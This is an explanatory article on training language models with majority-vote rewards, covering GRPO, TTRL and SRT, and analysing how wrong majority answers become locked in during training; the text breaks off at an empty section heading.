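# When Majority-Vote Rewards Reinforce a Model's Wrong Answers

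## How a majority vote becomes a training reward

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that its parameters define. Developers first fit those parameters by having the model predict existing text. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, some procedure scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring responses more probable. In majority-vote training, the model answers the same question several times, and a response is rewarded if its answer matches the most common one. No one supplies the right answer. The method often makes models better at mathematics, but when the most common answer is wrong, it rewards the wrong answer.

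The parent method uses an answer key. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, named it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The older practice, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scored responses with a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict human preferences. RLVR replaces the reward model with a verification function, a fixed program that gives a set reward for a correct response and nothing for any other. In mathematics, the program extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with the true reference answer. The gold reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. This kind of training produced some of the best-known reasoning models, including the one described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which correctly answered 79.8 percent of the questions on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest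 for high-school students.

Writing answer keys takes human labour, and it becomes harder as models approach or pass the experts who would write them. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives these as the two reasons for wanting rewards that don't need labels. It sorts such rewards by source. External rewards draw on something outside the model, such as a large body of text. Intrinsic rewards use only the model's own signals, either its confidence in the tokens it writes or the agreement among several of its responses. Majority voting is an intrinsic reward based on agreement. It needs answers that a program can extract and compare, and there is no obvious way to do this with essays, so nearly all the work concerns mathematics.

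### One training step

Suppose a model is being trained on the question "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" The correct answer is 24, but the training program does not have access to it. The program runs the model on the question eight times, choosing tokens with some randomness so that the responses differ. Each complete response is called a rollout. The program then extracts the final answer from each rollout and counts how many times each answer appears.

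Suppose that three of eight rollouts end in 24. Two end in 22 because they leave out 1 and 360. One ends in 12 because it drops the prime factor 5, one in 6 because it multiplies the exponents without first adding one to each, and one in 20 because of an arithmetic slip. The most common answer is 24, with a vote share of 37.5 percent. (Researchers in this field loosely call the most common answer the "majority" even when it has less than half the votes.) So 24 becomes the pseudo-label, the answer that the program treats as correct although nobody has checked it. The majority-vote reward is 1 for the rollouts that end in 24 and 0 for the other five.

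A reward of 1 carries little information by itself. If every rollout earned 1, there would be nothing to prefer. What drives the update is the advantage, which measures how far a rollout's reward lies above or below the average of its group. One widely used recipe is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

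$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

In the example, the eight rewards have a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484, so the agreeing rollouts get (1 − 0.375)/0.484 and the others get (0 − 0.375)/0.484.

| Final answer | Rollouts | Majority-vote reward | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 22 | 2 | 0 | −0.77 |
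| 20 | 1 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | −0.77 |

The update then changes the model's parameters so as to raise the probability of rollouts with positive advantage and lower that of the rest. GRPO does this by giving the $t$-th token of rollout $i$ the score

$$s_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \bar{\rho}_{i,t}\hat{A}_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

and maximizing the average score, taken first over the tokens of each rollout, then over the rollouts in the group and over the questions. Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of the token under the model now in training, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it, and $\bar{\rho}_{i,t}$ is the same ratio clipped to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. The clipping removes any incentive to push that ratio beyond $1+\varepsilon$ for a favoured rollout, or below $1-\varepsilon$ for a disfavoured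 one, so a single step stays small. The last term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy; $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two probability distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. A rollout that factorizes 360 correctly and then forgets to count 1 and 360 has its sound steps pushed down along with its mistake.

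The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which the rewards hardly vary. If seven of the eight rollouts had agreed, each of the seven would get an advantage of +0.38, while the dissenter would get −2.65. If all eight had agreed, every reward would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. The textbook mentions a proposal to drop the division because of this extra weight, though the model would then learn less from hard questions where only a few rollouts succeed.

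This calculation doesn't use the true answer. Here the pseudo-label happens to be right, so each rollout's majority-vote reward equals its gold reward. If the counts of 22 and 24 were swapped, the program would compute the same advantages, but each rollout ending in 22 would get the +1.29. The majority would then be wrong, though the rollouts ending in 20, 12 and 6 would still correctly get a reward of 0.

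### Why a vote can teach anything

A model can improve by training on labels it produced itself because a vote among $k$ responses can be more accurate than a single response. The average accuracy of a single response is called pass@1, and the accuracy of the vote is called maj@k. In the divisor example, a response picked at random is right three times in eight, while the vote is right. As long as maj@k exceeds pass@1 overall, the pseudo-labels are more accurate than the typical sample, so training the model to match them should raise its accuracy.

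The usual explanation for the gap, given for example in the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), is that many lines of reasoning lead to the one right answer, while faulty reasoning tends to produce different wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.6 and one particular wrong answer otherwise. A majority vote over nine samples is then correct about 73 percent of the time, and a vote over forty-one samples about 90 percent. The right answer can also win when its probability is below one half. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30 percent of the time. If its errors are diverse enough that no single wrong answer reaches 30 percent, a vote over enough samples still finds the right one.

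Measured gaps can be large. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the same guide gives 56.5 percent for single chains of reasoning from Google's PaLM-540B and 74.4 percent for a vote among forty. The gap also appears in a much stronger model: *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) lists 71.0 percent on AIME 2024 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, and 86.7 percent with majority voting. (That analysis mistakes the vote for a change in the training; it is only a different way of reading off an answer.)

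Voting was first used to answer questions, under the name self-consistency. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) reported that a vote over forty sampled outputs beat a single answer on arithmetic for all four models tested. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), Huang, Gu and colleagues then fine-tuned a 540-billion-parameter model on its own high-agreement solutions, without an answer key, and raised its GSM8K score from 74.4 to 82.1 percent.

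### Two methods from 2025

Reinforcement learning turned this from a round or two of fine-tuning into a continuing loop. Two groups proposed nearly the same loop at about the same time.

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe Test-Time Reinforcement Learning, which trains a model on a test's questions, without their answers, using majority-vote rewards. According to the project page, PRIME-RL's *TTRL* (2025), this takes little more than a new reward function in an existing training program. In the main result, the pass@1 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model of 7 billion parameters specialized in mathematics, rose by about 211 percent on AIME 2024, to roughly three times its starting accuracy. Zuo and colleagues also report that trained models consistently beat the majority vote of the model they started from and came close to models trained on the same test questions with the true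 answers.

Training can raise accuracy above that of the starting vote because the program takes a fresh vote from the current model at every step. If training merely taught the model to reproduce the original vote in each single response, accuracy would stop at the original maj@k. With fresh votes, a model that has improved on some questions can produce better votes on others, so pseudo-label accuracy, the fraction of questions whose pseudo-label is the true answer, can climb during training. For the same reason, a model that gets worse will produce worse labels for its own training.

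The headline number needs some care because AIME 2024 has only thirty questions, each worth 3.3 percentage points. PRIME-RL lists three independent runs with a preview version of the code, scored on one response per question, generated by taking the most probable token at each step. The runs agree well, with two scoring 43.3 percent (thirteen questions right) and one scoring 46.7 percent (fourteen).

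The other method is Self-Rewarded Training, or SRT, from Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. Each iteration draws a small batch of questions, samples several solutions to each, finds the most common answer, gives a reward of 1 to solutions that match it and 0 to the rest, and updates the model once. The update can use any common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The experiments, again with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, used batches of 16 questions with 32 rollouts each. The vote excluded rollouts without a readable final answer, and the update excluded questions for which no rollout had one. The experiments used RLOO instead of GRPO. RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation. The vote requires no extra compute because ordinary RLVR already samples 16 to 64 rollouts per question.

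### Training on the test, and training for it

The main results of the two papers measure different things. In the first use, the model trains on the same questions it is scored on, though it never sees the true answers. But a gain of this kind shows only that the model now does better on those questions. Anyone who can sample the model enough times to train it this way could also submit its majority vote without training, which takes less compute, so the trained model should be compared with that vote. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the test questions and compared maj@32 (the accuracy of a majority vote over 32 responses) before and after, the gains were real but fairly small, and larger on the bigger test sets. TTRL's 211 percent gain is consistent with this because it compares single responses before and after. Much of what training adds here is that a single response reaches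 an accuracy that previously took a vote over many.

In the second use, the model trains on one set of questions and is tested on another, so the updates have to teach something that carries over. In SRT's main experiments, which are of this kind, Shafayat and colleagues trained separately on three collections: 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset, 919 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, and the 17,398 problems of DAPO, a harder set drawn mostly from a website for competition mathematics. They tested on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, another American contest, and averaged pass@1 over the three. At its best point, SRT roughly doubled the base model's accuracy with each collection. With MATH and the old AIME problems, it matched the peak of training with gold rewards, within statistical uncertainty. With DAPO, it reached about 75 percent of the final accuracy that gold rewards gave, between 400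 and 600 steps, and then declined.

The uses also differ in how often the model sees each question. A test-time run repeats the same few dozen or few hundred questions. By contrast, SRT training on DAPO, at 16 questions a step, peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 questions, well short of one pass through the set. When the training questions are also the test, a wrong majority trains the model to give a wrong answer to a question it will be marked on. Otherwise, the wrong answer may never come up again, and the harm depends on what the model learns from the reasoning that led to it.

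Both uses assume that agreement among a model's responses correlates with correctness, an assumption He and colleagues find behind every reward of this family. The reward measures only agreement, so, as Shafayat and colleagues observe, a model could earn the maximum by giving the same answer to every question. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a formal account of when such labels are reliable. In the example of the divisors of 360, the correct answer won by one vote. The next question is what the same loop does to a model when its most common answer is wrong.

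## When the vote picks a wrong answer

In the divisor example, 24 won with three votes out of eight, and 22 came second with two. Suppose those counts match the model's actual probabilities, so that each response has a 37.5 percent chance of ending in 24 and a 25 percent chance of ending in 22. If the program drew another eight rollouts, 22 would get more votes than 24 about a quarter of the time. The program would then reward a wrong answer even though the model is more likely to give the right one. Drawing more rollouts would fix this, because in a large enough batch the vote shares would be close to the probabilities. But if the model were more likely to answer 22 than 24, a larger batch would make 22 more likely to win.

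*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives these two errors separate names. Population-majority bias occurs when the model's most probable answer is wrong. ("Population" here means all the responses the model could produce, as opposed to the few that the program draws.) Finite-rollout variation is the chance that the winner of a particular batch differs from the model's most probable answer. Both describe the model at one training step, so both can change with every update.

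### Votes between two answers

The paper works out the error exactly for questions that have only two possible answers. For a question $x$, let $B(x)$ be 1 if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let $V_m(x)$ be the probability that a vote among $m$ rollouts misses the most probable answer, and let $U_m(x)$ be the probability that the vote is wrong. Then

$$U_m(x) = B(x) + \big(1 - 2B(x)\big)\,V_m(x).$$

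If the most probable answer is right, $B = 0$ and the equation reduces to $U = V$, so the vote is wrong only when the batch's majority differs from that answer. If the most probable answer is wrong, $B = 1$ and $U = 1 - V$. With two possible answers, the vote is then correct only when the right answer wins a majority of the batch by chance.

The size of $V$ depends on how far the model is from being evenly split. If a single rollout is right with probability $\rho(x)$, then

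$$V_m(x) \le \exp\!\Big(-2m\,\big(\rho(x)-\tfrac12\big)^2\Big).$$

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent draws is likely to stray from its expected value. The variation shrinks exponentially as the number of rollouts $m$ grows, and much faster when the model clearly favours one answer, but the bias term does not contain $m$.

The table below gives the probability of a wrong majority vote on questions that the model answers correctly 60 percent of the time and on questions that it answers correctly 40 percent of the time. The last column is for a hypothetical set of 100 questions, with 70 at 60 percent and 30 at 40 percent.

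| Rollouts | Vote wrong at 60% accuracy | Vote wrong at 40% accuracy | Wrong labels in the mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 46% |
| 9 | 27% | 73% | 41% |
| 41 | 10% | 90% | 34% |
| 65 | 5% | 95% | 32% |

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, adding jurors makes the majority verdict more likely to be wrong.

In the mixed set, going from one rollout to 65 raises the share of correct labels from 54 to 68 percent. All of that improvement comes from the questions the model answers correctly 60 percent of the time. On the other thirty questions, a single response is right 40 percent of the time, but the vote is right only 5 percent of the time. So maj@k can exceed pass@1 over a whole test even though voting makes labels much less accurate on nearly a third of its questions. More rollouts cannot bring the share of wrong labels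 below 30 percent, because the model's most probable answer is wrong on 30 percent of the questions. The paper proves that if the model's accuracy on every question is at least $\gamma$ away from one half, the average error of the vote lies within $e^{-2m\gamma^2}$ of the share of questions whose most probable answer is wrong.

The exponential bound is loose at the batch sizes people use. At 60 percent accuracy, it caps the chance that the vote misses the favourite at 84 percent with 9 rollouts and 27 percent with 65, while the true rates are 27 and 5 percent. But it correctly captures the role of the gap. If a model is right 52 percent of the time on some question, a vote among 65 rollouts still fails about 37 percent of the time, and reducing that to 5 percent would take roughly 1,700 rollouts. TTRL-style training typically uses 32 or 64. So on questions where the model is nearly evenly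 split, the pseudo-label is close to a coin toss and may flip from one visit to the next without any real change in the model.

Experiments give some support to the part of the theory that concerns sampling. The same paper compares runs with 16, 32 and 64 rollouts per question. Each run trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct (a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model already tuned to follow instructions) for 80 passes over the 83 questions of an AMC test. With more rollouts, the accuracy of the pseudo-labels fluctuated less and the model's accuracy rose more steadily. The bound predicts this, but this comparison can't show how many of the remaining wrong labels came from bias.

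### When there are many possible answers

Most mathematics questions have far more than two possible answers, so the right answer can win the vote even if the model gives it less than half the time, as long as no single wrong answer is more common.

Take again a model that is right 30 percent of the time on some question. If the other 70 percent is spread evenly over five wrong answers, each has 14 percent. In a batch of 64 rollouts, the right answer gets about 19 votes on average and each wrong answer about 9, so the right answer usually wins. Now suppose the model is still right 30 percent of the time, but one wrong answer has 40 percent and the remaining 30 percent is scattered over many others. The right answer still gets about 19 votes on average, but the most common wrong answer gets about 26. The right answer now wins only about one majority vote in six, and with 256 rollouts it wins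 fewer than three in a hundred.

If there are $K$ equally likely wrong answers, the right answer is the most likely one when its probability exceeds $1/(K+1)$. This threshold is 50 percent for one wrong answer and about 17 percent for five. It is highest with one wrong answer because all the errors then support the same rival. When a model's accuracy on a question is above 50 percent, the right answer is always its most likely one. Below 50 percent, whether the right answer is the most likely one also depends on how concentrated the errors are.

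Hoeffding's inequality covers this case too. If the right answer has probability $p$ and a particular wrong answer has a smaller probability $q$, the chance that the wrong answer gets at least as many votes is at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{m}{2}\,(p-q)^2\Big).$$

With two answers, $p - q$ is twice the distance between $p$ and one half, and the expression reduces to the earlier bound. With more than two, summing the expression over all the wrong answers bounds the chance that any of them wins or ties, so the bound depends on the correct answer's lead over each wrong answer.

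With more than two possible answers, the split into bias and variation is no longer exact. When the favourite is right, a vote that misses it is still always wrong. But when the favourite is wrong, a vote that misses it may pick another wrong answer, so the vote errs with probability at least $1 - V$, and often more. Sampling noise therefore corrects fewer labels than it does with two answers.

Whether errors concentrate on one answer depends on what causes them. Arithmetic slips tend to scatter because a slip can produce almost any number, while a mistaken idea about the question produces the same number every time. In the divisor example, every rollout that leaves out 1 and 360 but is otherwise sound arrives at 22. Sampling many rollouts does not help here because, although they are independent given the question, they all come from the same model and therefore from a distribution that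 contains the misconception.

Wu, Tan and colleagues observe in *Beyond Majority Voting* that correct solutions to complex reasoning tasks are often a minority of the samples. The vote can still pick the correct answer in that case, as the 30 percent example shows, but it fails when a larger group of rollouts agrees on a wrong answer.

### How often majorities are wrong

In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) measured how often the majority answer was wrong on three mathematics benchmarks and found that the share "rises sharply with difficulty". The table below shows their results for a vote among 16 responses. The model appears to be Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before any reinforcement learning, since the single-response scores listed alongside the votes match that model's. The last column is 100 percent minus the accuracy of the vote.

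| Benchmark | Single response right | Vote among 16 right | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 32.7% | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| AMC | 28.6% | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 80.8% |

This model's majority answer is wrong on 175 of the 500 questions (35 percent) in MATH-500, a sample from the MATH dataset, and on about 24 of the 30 in AIME 2024. Majority-vote training from this model on AIME 2024 therefore starts with roughly four wrong pseudo-labels for every right one.

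Voting still improves accuracy in every row. On AIME 2024, the vote is about two and a half times as accurate as a single response, but four in five majority answers are still wrong. A vote can therefore be more accurate than its average voter even when most of the labels it produces are false.

The rows for MATH-500 and AMC also show that similar single-response accuracy can lead to very different accuracy after voting. The two differ by about 4 points for a single response and by almost 16 points after voting. This pattern would appear if errors were more concentrated on AMC, or if accuracy varied more from question to question there. For example, if a model always solves 29 percent of the questions and never solves the rest, voting can't raise its score.

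These shares describe one small model, not the benchmarks themselves. It is a base model, which has not been tuned to follow instructions, and such models lose marks for badly formatted or unfinished answers as well as for bad mathematics. The instruction-tuned version averages 73.2 percent on MATH-500 for a single response in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, with somewhat different sampling settings, so it probably has fewer wrong majorities there. A stronger model would have fewer still on all three sets, though it could have the same problem on harder questions.

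The shares also combine bias with sampling variation. Sixteen rollouts is a small batch, so some majorities are right or wrong only by chance and would reverse if the program drew several hundred. Separating bias from variation would take a much larger batch for each question and the answer key.

### What a high vote share means

One possible way to deal with wrong majorities is to trust only decisive votes, and vote shares vary enough to allow this. When the 1.5-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model answered each of the 83 AMC questions 32 times, its answers were nearly unanimous on some questions and widely scattered on others.

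A vote share, however, measures how stable the label is. Suppose 29 of 32 rollouts agree. If the model gave that answer only half the time, at least 29 rollouts would give it in about one batch in 780,000. The answer is therefore almost certainly the model's most common one, and another batch would almost certainly produce the same label. This rules out finite-rollout variation, but the label could still be wrong. In an AIME 2025 run with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, scheduled for 240 passes over the questions, the average vote share climbed towards 100 percent while almost all the labels remained wrong.

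On average, higher vote shares may still go with better labels. Yu, He and colleagues, in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of the noise in the rewards comes from responses with medium consistency, those whose answers are neither rare nor dominant. This makes sense because a rare answer is usually wrong and usually gets no reward, while a dominant one is often right. How often a dominant answer is right depends on the questions. If a model is near-unanimous on 82 questions in a set and right on 80 of them, a near-unanimous vote there is correct about 98 percent of the time. On a harder set, the same model might be near-unanimous on 16 questions and right on only 4, so the same vote share would be correct 25 percent of the time. Telling these situations apart requires an answer key for at least a sample of the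 questions, because the vote shares can be the same in both.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* describes this as a general limit, stating that population-majority bias is "generally unidentifiable" without external supervision. Suppose a model faces two questions, each with two possible answers, and gets the first right 60 percent of the time and the second right 40 percent of the time. On both questions, it gives one answer with probability 60 percent and the other with probability 40 percent. The vote counts therefore follow the same distribution, as does anything calculated from them, such as the size of the lead. A rule that uses only the counts has to treat the two questions alike, so it either accepts a wrong label along with the right one or rejects both. More rollouts would give more precise estimates of the two probabilities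 but wouldn't show which answer is correct. The truth of an answer plays no part in generating the votes, so the votes can't carry information about it unless something else links popularity to truth.

That something can be a broad assumption, such as that the model is usually right on questions of this type. It can also be evidence about the particular question beyond the counts of final answers, which are all the argument above covers. A program can run code to check a calculation, as Liao and colleagues do, or have the model compare the competing solutions, as Wu and Tan's group does. In *Self-Harmony*, Wang, Huang and colleagues found that when a question was reworded, correct answers stayed significantly more consistent than wrong ones in all the models they tested. Their explanation is that sound reasoning follows the meaning of a question, while some popular errors depend on its wording.

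Rewording a question can provide information that the vote count doesn't, because two questions with identical vote counts can behave differently when reworded. Like voting, rewording needs no answer key, though checking that it works does. It can only expose errors caused by the wording. For example, a model that doesn't count a number as a divisor of itself will leave 360 out of the divisors of 360 however the question is worded.

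## How an update strengthens a wrong majority

Suppose that 45 percent of a model's responses to a question end in the same wrong answer, 35 percent end in the correct one, and the other 20 percent are spread over many different answers. In a large enough batch of rollouts, the wrong answer wins the vote and earns the reward. The size of the update depends on the training settings, but the update makes the leading answer more likely whether or not it is correct. This effect is easiest to see when the model trains repeatedly on only one question.

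### The optimum under a KL penalty

He and colleagues begin with the standard objective, which trades reward against drift from a reference copy of the model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big].$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is a response, $r$ is its reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward stays fixed, the best possible model is

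$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerators over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. To check this, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective, which then becomes

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|x)\big].$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at $\pi=\pi^*$.

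A majority-vote reward is either 1 or 0. The formula therefore multiplies the probability of every response that ends in the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves the others alone, and rescales the total to one. If responses ending in the majority answer have a combined probability $p$, the new value is

$$p^*=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

This is larger than $p$ whenever $p$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The true answer does not appear in the formula.

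### A wrong answer over three rounds

This calculation uses the question from the start of the section, with $\beta$ set to about 1.44 so that each round doubles the weight of the majority answer. Each round starts from the model the previous round produced and uses it as the reference. The last column shows the same calculation with an answer key, where the weight of the correct answer doubles instead.

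| Round | Wrong answer, majority-vote reward | Correct answer, majority-vote reward | Correct answer, gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 45% | 35% | 35% |
| 1 | 62% | 24% | 52% |
| 2 | 77% | 15% | 68% |
| 3 | 87% | 8% | 81% |

In the first round, the wrong answer's weight doubles from 45 to 90 while the other answers keep a combined weight of 55, so its share rises to 62 percent (90 out of 145). The correct answer's share falls only because the weights are rescaled to total 100 percent. It shrinks at the same rate as the share of the scattered errors, which drops from 20 percent to 5 over several rounds.

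The vote also becomes harder to overturn. At the start, the correct answer would outvote the wrong one in about one in six batches of 64 rollouts. After one round, it would do so in about one in four thousand. If the correct answer won the first vote, however, it would rise to 52 percent, the wrong answer would fall to 33 percent, and later rounds would most likely favour the correct answer. Early luck can therefore matter on a close question, but real updates are much smaller than a doubling, so one lucky vote has less effect, and over many votes the answer that leads at the start usually wins. Eventually the wrong answer may become so dominant that training no longer displaces it, a state called lock-in.

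The example depends on renewing the reference every round. If the reference stayed fixed at the starting model, the optimum would not move after the first round, and the wrong answer would stop at 62 percent however long training ran. A strong penalty can therefore limit a wrong majority, though it would limit a correct one just as much. Many runs use a penalty too weak to do this. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) sets the coefficient to 0.0001 in its experiments. The multiplier $e^{1/\beta}$ is then $e^{10{,}000}$, so the optimum is practically 100 percent even with a fixed reference.

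### The convergence theorem

In ordinary training, the program takes a new vote after each update, and one update covers only part of the distance to the optimum. If $p_k$ is the majority answer's probability at step $k$, and $\eta_k$ is the fraction of the distance that the update covers, then

$$p_{k+1}=p_k+\eta_k\,(p^*_{k+1}-p_k).$$

He et al. (ICLR 2026) prove that $p_k$ converges to 1 under two assumptions. Majority stability means that every vote returns the same answer as the first, and effective learning means that the probability of that answer rises at every step. The proof requires a stronger version of the second assumption, that $\eta_k$ never drops below some fixed positive number, because a probability that rises at every step can still level off below 1.

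Once $p_k$ is close to 1, each update multiplies the remaining gap by about

$$1-\eta\,(1-e^{-1/\beta}).$$

If every update reaches the optimum ($\eta=1$), this expression becomes $e^{-1/\beta}$, the rate given in the theorem. In the doubling example, the gap would then halve with each step. If each update covered a tenth of the distance to the optimum, the gap would shrink by 5 percent a step and take about 14 steps to halve. In the limit, every response ends in the answer that won the first vote. The reasoning can still vary, because responses that reach this answer keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model.

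This argument depends mainly on majority stability, meaning that the wrong answer keeps its lead throughout training. Without it, another answer could take the lead partway through, and the same dynamics would then strengthen that answer instead. He et al. argue that with enough rollouts, the vote finds the model's most probable answer, and that this answer stays the most probable because its probability keeps rising. That is certainly true if its probability is above one half, but below one half, another answer can rise faster and overtake it.

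This can't happen in the formula for the optimum, because the probabilities of all the other answers shrink in proportion. In a neural network, however, responses with different answers share steps. In the divisor example, rewarding the rollouts that end in 22 also makes their correct factorization of 360 more likely. The rollouts that end in 24 need the same factorization, so an update in favour of 22 could raise the probability of 24 as well.

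### Tests on single questions

To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, for 50 steps with 1,024 rollouts per step. The model was presumably Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the paper's default. The majority answer stayed the same throughout training on all four problems. Its share of the votes started between 7 and 15 percent, rose to 18 to 40 percent by step 10 and 80 to 91 percent by step 20, and ended above 98 percent.

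This is good evidence that voting sharpens a model on an isolated question. It's weaker evidence about wrong majorities, since the paper doesn't say whether any of these four majorities were wrong. Two of the problem numbers also appear in another experiment in the paper, where the model's most favoured response was correct from the start, so at least those two majorities were probably right.

The large batches also made stability easier to achieve. He and colleagues consider 8 rollouts reasonably stable in practice. But the leading answer on one of the four problems had 6.6 percent of the probability, and more than half of all batches of 8 would not contain an answer with that probability. Early votes on such a question would switch between answers, and a different answer could eventually win.

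In a further test, the program sampled 8 rollouts for each of 1,024 questions, fixed the rewards, and made 1,024 small updates from them without taking fresh votes. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum of 1, as the formula predicts for a reward that stays constant. Accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 fell to zero. The theorem doesn't predict this drop in accuracy, because it covers only the training questions and allows correct majorities to grow too. Training that long on fixed labels evidently damaged the model in ways that a single-question calculation leaves out.

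Wrong answers do appear in a set of 25 single-problem runs, again on MATH-500 with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Each run lasted 100 passes with 8 rollouts. The reward was the average log-probability of a response's tokens, so these runs test sharpening in general, not voting. He and colleagues tracked the model's greedy answer, the one it gives when it always picks the most probable next token. In 22 of the 25 runs, the greedy answer stayed correct or stayed wrong throughout while the model grew more confident. Two runs went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In the two that improved, the response with the highest reward was usually correct even though the greedy answer was not.

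### A similar result with separate parameters

Zhang, Yao and colleagues had published a related proposition the year before, in the paper that introduces CoVo, a reward based on the intermediate steps of a solution. According to the proposition, majority-vote training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, so if that answer is false, the model is rewarded for a mistake. They call this "model collapse", although for a single question it is closer to lock-in, because a large, lasting fall in accuracy across many questions requires more than one confident error.

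He and colleagues assume that the majority is stable, while Zhang and colleagues make other assumptions from which stability follows. They treat the model as a table with a separate adjustable score for every possible answer to every question. They also assume that training moves in infinitely small steps and that the KL penalty is small. If the vote always selects the most likely answer, training raises that answer's score and lowers all the others, so it remains the most likely. The proposition doesn't cover small batches, in which the vote can select a different answer.

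Their equations also show that the correct answer can do worse than in the doubling example. An update lowers the score of each losing answer in proportion to how often the model gives it, so a common losing answer's score falls more than a rare one's. If the scattered 20 percent in the question with the 45 percent wrong answer consists of twenty answers at 1 percent each, then at the start of training the correct answer's probability shrinks about three and a half times as fast, in relative terms, as that of any rare error. When the correct answer is the runner-up, a wrong majority suppresses it more than any other answer.

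### How GRPO weights the votes

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the size of the push depends on the vote share. If a fraction $p$ of the rollouts match the pseudo-label, the rewards have a mean of $p$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The advantages are therefore

$$A_{\text{majority}}=\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad A_{\text{other}}=-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

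The last column of the table is the majority advantage multiplied by the vote share. This equals the total upward push on the majority answer divided by the number of rollouts.

| Vote share | Advantage of a majority rollout | Advantage of any other rollout | Total upward push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +4.36 | −0.23 | 0.22 |
| 25% | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 50% | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 75% | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
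| 90% | +0.33 | −3.00 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0 | none | 0 |

Each rollout that matches the majority answer gets the largest advantage when the majority is weakest, and weak majorities tend to be the least reliable. A rollout that agrees with a 25 percent majority gets about five times the advantage of one that agrees with a 90 percent majority. Fewer rollouts match a weak majority, though, so their total push is greatest when the vote share is one half. Dividing by the standard deviation still favours weak votes, because it raises the total push of a 5 percent vote from 19 percent to 44 percent of that of a 50 percent vote.

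The more lopsided the vote, the more heavily the update penalizes each rollout that disagrees, such as the one in eight in the first section. If 63 of 64 rollouts agree on a wrong answer and the last one is correct, the correct rollout gets an advantage of −7.94 and the others get +0.13 each. With an answer key, the correct rollout would get +7.94.

A unanimous vote gives the model nothing to learn from because every rollout earns the same reward. An answer key wouldn't change that if all 64 rollouts were wrong, since they would all earn 0. But when a correct rollout appears, rewards based on an answer key strongly reinforce it, while majority-vote rewards strongly suppress it. A KL penalty, if used, may pull the model back towards its reference and restore a few correct responses, but the next vote will penalize them. Majority-vote training therefore can't correct a unanimous wrong answer.

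### Vote shares in a real run

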